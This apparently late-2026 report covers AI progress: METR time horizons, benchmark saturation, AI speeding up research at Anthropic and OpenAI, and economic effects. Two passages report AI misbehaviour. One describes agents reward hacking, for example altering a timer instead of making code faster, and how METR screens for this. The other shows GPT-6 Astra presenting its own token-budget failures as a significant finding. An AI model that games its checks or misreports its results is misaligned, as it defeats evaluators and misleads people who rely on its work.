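| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 2.6 months |
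| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 3.3 months |

Progress was slow for a year after GPT-4, sped up sharply during 2024, and has been fairly steady since. The individual horizon estimates are too uncertain to show more than this. For example, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about 3 to 12 hours, so the doubling time in the last row could be from 2.5 to 5.6 months.

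Forecasts based on the older trend have proved too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then reached about 40 hours with more than three months of the year left.

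### How reliable are the horizons?

METR has measured human times for very few of its longest tasks. In the January collection, 31 tasks were supposed to take at least eight hours, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. Models were also completing most of the tasks by then, which left few that could separate better models from worse ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimated.

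These errors affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every human time were half its true value, correcting the error would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

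Two of the errors bias the horizon estimates in opposite directions. METR thinks its human times are too long because the people it hires lack an employee's background. But it averages only successful attempts, leaving out people who worked for hours and failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

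Agents can also score well without doing the work. An agent that has to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead, a form of reward hacking. METR searches for such cases with keywords and language models, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. It has also changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. A sufficiently subtle exploit would still escape these checks and count as a success.

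Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted success better on all 12 of their scoring metrics when tested on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. On their curve, difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

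Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results partly supports METR's trend. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The straight-line formula averages over the flat stretch, so METR's graph tracks ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than METR has tested. Going from a week to ten weeks may therefore not require the same gain in ability as going from four hours to a week.

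METR defends the exponential mainly because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not yet slowed, and small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. It also found similar exponential growth in other subjects, though at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time humans took was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

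*WeirdML time horizons*, an independent check, finds that time horizons doubled slightly more slowly, every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. It relies on language models' estimates of how long each task would take a human researcher, because timing people was too expensive. As with METR's data, errors in these estimates would affect the rate if they grew with the length of the task, but not if they were constant.

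### How quickly do models master new tests?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's own paper. Six months later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

That result used software adapted to OpenAI's models. Arbisoft's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra scored 98.6% with the adapted software, but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software at its highest reasoning setting. Even the lower score is a large gain in half a year, but the adapted software added about 36 percentage points. Progress was similarly quick on the strategy game Slay the Spire. Epoch AI reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

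Such leaps exaggerate the underlying pace. Designers usually choose problems just out of reach of current models. If the problems are all about equally hard, a modest gain in ability takes models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. In the ECI formula, raising a score from 1% to 99% takes 9.2 units of ability when a is 1, but only 3.1 when a is 3. Developers also work hardest on the tests that get the most attention.

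Many benchmarks have faults. In October, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It approved one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

### Work that a computer cannot score

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for AI research, which involves deciding which questions are worth asking and whether an argument holds up. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

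METR had seen signs of this gap in earlier research. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

To test whether models could do its employees' jobs, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, with a score of 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

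The criteria that remain may be the hardest ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that automation is 65% complete. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone who trusted that result would have been misled, however well Astra had done everything else.

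In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard, even though two had the highest ECI scores.

Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now uses AI for part of that work. Removing tasks that models can already do lowers the average score. The example also shows how steady improvement can have sudden effects, since a person still has to check everything when a model meets 90% of the criteria, but no longer has to once it meets all of them.

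The METR and Epoch tests are too new to show how fast judgment is improving. The best evidence of a trend comes from the Remote Labor Index. In it, agents attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent matched the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index was released in late 2025. Some of the gain came from better software around the models.

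Whether this improvement is fast depends on the scale, as Lewis would expect, because successes rose sixfold while failures fell by only 14%. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is getting better only at work that computers can check.

### One change of pace, or continuing acceleration?

A single exponential trend since 2019 no longer fits the data well. The ECI and METR's time horizons both show faster progress since 2024, and METR found much longer horizons for 2026 than the long-run trend predicted.

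A one-time speed-up in 2024 fits the public data best. Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier as a straight line since the first reasoning models, and METR's November doubling time is no shorter than its January estimate for models since 2024. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

There are some signs of further acceleration. If the ECI frontier had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have reached about 167 or 168 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about half a year ahead of that trend. This is only one model, though, and the frontier had gained just 11 points in the year to August 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

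It may take another year of data to settle the matter. The index will gain 14 points over the next year if progress stays at its current rate, and 21 if the rate rises steadily to 28 points a year by the end of that year. Fable 5.2 is already above the line by about as much as the seven-point difference between those two gains.

The current pace is fast even if it doesn't increase further. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach that length around May 2028. At the old doubling time of seven months, they would reach it at the end of 2029.

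Progress has not begun to slow, although it should have by now if rapid growth in reinforcement learning were the only cause of the faster pace. Developers expected that growth to last only a year or two. Either they found ways to continue it, or something else took over, such as larger training runs, better data or AI's own contribution to research.

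## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research at the leading developers, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

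Uplift and research acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Research acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. Uplift should normally be much larger than research acceleration, because progress also depends on chips for experiments and on bigger training runs, and faster researchers don't produce more of either.

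### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

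The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this looks like a speed-up beyond the one that began in 2024.

The result depends heavily on how METR analyses the data, with reasonable alternatives giving anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

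METR's overall judgment is "around twice", with a wider margin of error than the confidence interval. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now get most of the answers right on many of the benchmarks used to make it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

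The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to read it. On the other hand, METR does not seem to have simply confirmed its expectations, since its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

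### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, enough to raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one by itself. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and has had to withhold its reasons. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

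But training compute is only part of the computing power a developer uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's guess understates the contribution of the chips that run experiments. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below 50% once this extra compute is included.

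He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose labour and compute both become 2.5 times as large as they would have been on their old trends. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, software progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra labour from AI, it would be only about 1.5 times as fast (2.5^0.45), and without the extra compute, about 1.7 times (2.5^0.55). Removing either increase would eliminate more than half of the speedup, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

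The extra compute is also partly an effect of AI, because Anthropic would have less use for it if its researchers had fewer ideas to test. To judge whether AI started the acceleration, one can reasonably count that compute as AI's contribution. But Tadepalli's way of counting is better for predicting a software intelligence explosion, which has to run on a fixed stock of hardware. He also thinks that counting this way strengthens the case for regulations that limit research compute.

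### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models improve. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each being eight hours of one agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

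An agent can run for hours without achieving anything, so OpenAI also looked at what researchers produced. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute grew a lot over the same period, which could explain some of the rise. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen so far.

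A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish tasks without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

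Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

A rise in an agent's success rate from 23% to 46% can matter more than it sounds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes 2.8 hours on average, which saves almost nothing. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast, and at 79% it takes 1.1 hours, or about 2.7 times as fast. A small improvement in reliability therefore speeds up the researcher more when the agent is already fairly reliable.

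These success rates are OpenAI's own estimates for tasks that its researchers chose to delegate. The September study used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain cases. Researchers were giving agents harder work over time. The agents' real improvement was larger than the table shows if researchers increasingly delegated the harder tasks within each time band, and smaller if they learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

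People still steer much of the longer work. In the six months before the September study, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. They also set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

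Spending shows that OpenAI values the help. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 a day in the November study. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI could have sold some of that computing power to customers instead. But its researchers don't pay for the agents, so they may also use them for work that isn't worth the cost.

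Computing power seems to remain scarce even with AI's help. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the next week the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by using the freed chips for other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

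In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it could be wrong if those ratings are inaccurate about who led a piece of work or how much the work mattered.

The 26% figure, even if correct, does not measure how much faster research is going. If the work Claude led took no human time, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, they would finish 1.35 times as much as before (1/0.74). The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

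The rapid rise is more striking than the level, but it does not mean that Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", which suggest that it could do so soon.

Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents became common. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

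Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies an uplift of more than two. He assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before. In one simple version of his argument, research output depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do. If they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

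Newer figures give good reason to doubt that the code is as useful as before. In the third quarter, code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. The same formula would give an uplift of nearly seven (√45). It is hard to believe that uplift more than doubled in three months. More likely, agents are writing longer code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

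Tests with a fixed goal avoid this problem. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. But optimising code is one of the easiest kinds of research to score automatically, and code that engineers have tuned for years leaves less room for such gains.

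### Experiments on uplift

The direct way to measure uplift is to have people do similar tasks with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and expected most of them to take an hour or two. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

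The slowdown is poor evidence about AI today, because the developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and models have improved a great deal since. The developers' mistaken beliefs are still relevant, because companies often measure uplift by asking their staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey about AI provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions.

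METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. But METR (2026) calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Developers who gain most from AI also have the most reason to avoid a study that makes them work without it, or to leave out the tasks where they most want to use it. And when a developer runs several agents at once, it is hard to tell how long each task took.

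METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

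| Experiment | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | Developers with and without early-2025 AI | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| 2026 follow-up | Developers with and without newer AI | Some speed-up, of unknown size |
| November 2026 pilot | People using Fable 5 and people using Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

The pilot therefore measures the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the total benefit of AI. Fable 5 would make people about 2.7 times as fast as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 did not help at all.

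The pilot also counted only the time people spent actively working, not the time agents spent working by themselves. Agents working alone save a researcher time only if the researcher can do something else meanwhile. The pilot used a single task with a measurable goal, and AI is better suited to such tasks than to choosing what to research.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

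Cotra first separates the progress that comes from better algorithms from the progress that comes from larger training runs. Suppose each used to add one unit a month. If the total doubles from two units to four and training runs still add one, algorithms must add three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to add two units for every one from training runs, the total doubles from three to six, and algorithms must add five, or 2.5 times as many. Cotra therefore gets a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

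This step assumes that training compute did not also grow faster, an assumption METR's findings support. It also depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold, algorithms would now have to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before. If efficiency used to grow tenfold a year, 2.7 times as fast would be enough.

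Next, Cotra estimates how much labour this takes. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so more labour alone brings diminishing returns. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The answer is very sensitive to the exponent on labour:

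| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double the pace | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |

If experiments limit progress more than this formula allows, there may be no amount of labour that would be enough, in which case something else must have caused the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection would instead lower the labour requirement. If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, the labour needed would halve, to between 2 and 4.5 times.

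Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Suppose labour and experiment compute normally both have to double every year to keep progress steady. Suppose also that algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes 6.25 times the labour. After three months, researchers have made seven and a half months of ordinary progress, so their problems are as hard as they would normally have been four and a half months later. To keep up the pace with no extra compute, they need to multiply their labour by about 1.7, bringing it to 10.5 times the original amount.

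Cotra's own estimate is also about ten, though she says it could be much higher or lower. The range of four to nine still holds if good ideas are not running out, but the labour needed could soon be well above ten if they are running out quickly.

A tenfold uplift would help much more than having ten times as many employees, because the employees would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold speed-up as AI helping Anthropic as much as if its staff had no AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. In April 2026 Redwood Research thought even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

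The weakest part of the calculation is its starting point, the speedup in Anthropic's progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, algorithms have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour has to rise only 2.6- to 3.2-fold before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If progress is three times as fast, the same steps give 16 to 25 times the labour. METR considers speedups close to both ends of this range possible, so the calculation leaves open whether the uplift is large or extraordinary.

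Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally. Those reports are weak support, because the developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed so badly. The pilot does not provide much support either, because for Fable 5 to make people ten times as fast on that task, Opus 4.6 would already have had to make them more than five times as fast. Anthropic's staff have stronger internal models and far more computing power, so their uplift could be larger. A severalfold uplift at Anthropic now seems plausible, but the evidence for a tenfold uplift is weak.

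### Why public models can hide the acceleration

Developers use their best models for some time before anyone else can. METR wrote its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, but they became public only on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

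A growing delay before release can completely hide an acceleration, whereas a constant delay only makes it visible later. Suppose a developer's best internal model used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and now gains 28. If the delay grows from two months to eight over a year, the developer's public models still gain only 14 points that year, while its internal lead over them grows from about 5 points to about 19.

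Delays can grow for ordinary reasons, such as longer safety tests or too few chips to serve a large model to customers. Releases are also infrequent, so outsiders may have only two or three new scores to judge whether the pace has changed.

Anthropic's data show some of this effect. Mowshowitz doesn't think its internal models fit the view that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in pace, though he writes that someone could see that pattern in the public models alone. Anthropic earlier estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, so the internal models are more useful as evidence that the faster pace has continued than as a measure of its exact size.

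Outsiders also can't see how much computing power a company gives its own agents. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but a company can run many more agents on a problem than most customers could afford. Two companies with the same model could therefore get very different amounts of research from it.

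Companies' public statements can be less alarming than their private views. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

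The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. The company crosses it if capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The public data can't settle the question, because the estimate of 1.97 has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

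METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's judgment in November, almost four months later.

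## Is faster economic growth visible yet?

World economic growth has not sped up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, compared with 3.5% in 2025, as 后 (2026) reports in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. AI has probably raised US output by less than 1% so far. Most of that increase came from spending on data centres and from higher share prices, and little came from workers producing more per hour.

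### How far growth is from Christiano's test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in one year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 has already made the test hard to pass if the first one-year doubling is near. Suppose it begins at the start of 2029. The last four-year period before it runs from 2025 to 2028. Output will have grown by only 6.7% in the first half of that period (1.035 × 1.031), so it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. A later date leaves more time:

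| First one-year doubling begins | Growth needed to count as slow |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | 37% a year in 2027–2028 |
| January 2030 | 25% a year in 2027–2029 |
| January 2031 | 19% a year in 2027–2030 |

Unless growth jumps almost immediately, anyone who expects output to double in a single year before 2030 should therefore already expect what Christiano calls a fast takeoff, but people who expect that to happen in 2031 or later have little reason to change their minds yet.

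The United States is a better place to look for early effects, because it has most of the frontier developers and many of the data centres. Its economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Even if that pace lasted, output would take over 16 years to double.

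The 4.3% growth rate may not last. It is an annualised rate, which scales up three months of growth to a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter. These rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate from early data that growth will slow from 4.3% to 2.9% in the next quarter. The Bureau first estimated the 4.3% figure at 3.4%, and that revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than any plausible contribution from AI.

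### Data centres and imported chips

AI capex adds less to US output than its size suggests, because American companies import most of the equipment. Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $70 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $70 billion, so GDP rises by $30 billion, the part Americans produced. Imports are subtracted only to remove the foreign production included in the investment figure, so they do not reduce GDP.

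Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, rising US investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as rising imports of computers and chips subtracted from it. The net effect was not exactly zero, because the investment figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs Americans.

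In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026), who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with a simulated one in which the build-out never happened. He estimated that the build-out by itself raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. The accompanying rise in share prices added about as much again, because people spend more when their savings are worth more. Together they lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

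These effects are small partly because the economy was already close to full employment. Extra demand pushes up prices, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, and people build fewer houses. Furman warns that his result comes from only one model. In that model, the end of the boom would lower GDP by about as much as the boom raised it.

Chip production counts in full toward world output, because one country's imports are another's exports. The IMF expects South Korea to grow by 3.3% in 2026, helped by foreign demand for its chips. The capex of the nine cloud companies that TrendForce tracks is rising by about $490 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of world output. Without the estimated effect of higher memory prices, the rise is about $270 billion, or less than 0.3%. That is a noticeable part of 3.1% growth but would be a very small part of 19% growth.

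Construction also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If the nine companies spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, output would stay higher, but their capex would add nothing to growth in 2027. For growth to keep rising, AI has to increase what the rest of the economy can produce. The IMF says it remains to be seen whether the investment will do this.

### Is productivity rising?

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In US businesses outside farming, it grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at 4.9% and hours did not change. This figure is as erratic as GDP growth, and the Bureau had first put it at 3.6%, so averages over longer periods are more useful:

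| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but that period includes three years before ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was only 0.1 percentage points above the average since 2019. Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Furman thinks there are signs of a small gain from AI "if you squint", but he calls them debatable.

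The gains are also uneven. Over the past year productivity rose by 5.0% in corporations outside finance, but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

Hiring has been weak for an economy growing this fast. Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Companies using AI instead of hiring could explain this, but so could a shortage of new workers. Studies that compare similar workers or firms can better separate these explanations.

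### What studies of workers and firms find

AI can make people more productive at particular jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. In the version of the study published in 2025, they compared agents who already had the assistant with those who did not, and found that it raised problems solved per hour by about 15%.

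The effect is much smaller across many occupations. In a study published in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but their pay and hours changed much like those of comparable workers. The researchers could rule out average effects on pay and hours larger than 1%.

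Savings of that size are hard to see in national statistics. If such workers do a third of all work and use all of the 3% saved to produce more, output per hour rises by 1%. Over two years, that is half a percentage point a year, much less than the usual variation from one quarter to the next. But the Danish data end in 2024, before coding agents became common.

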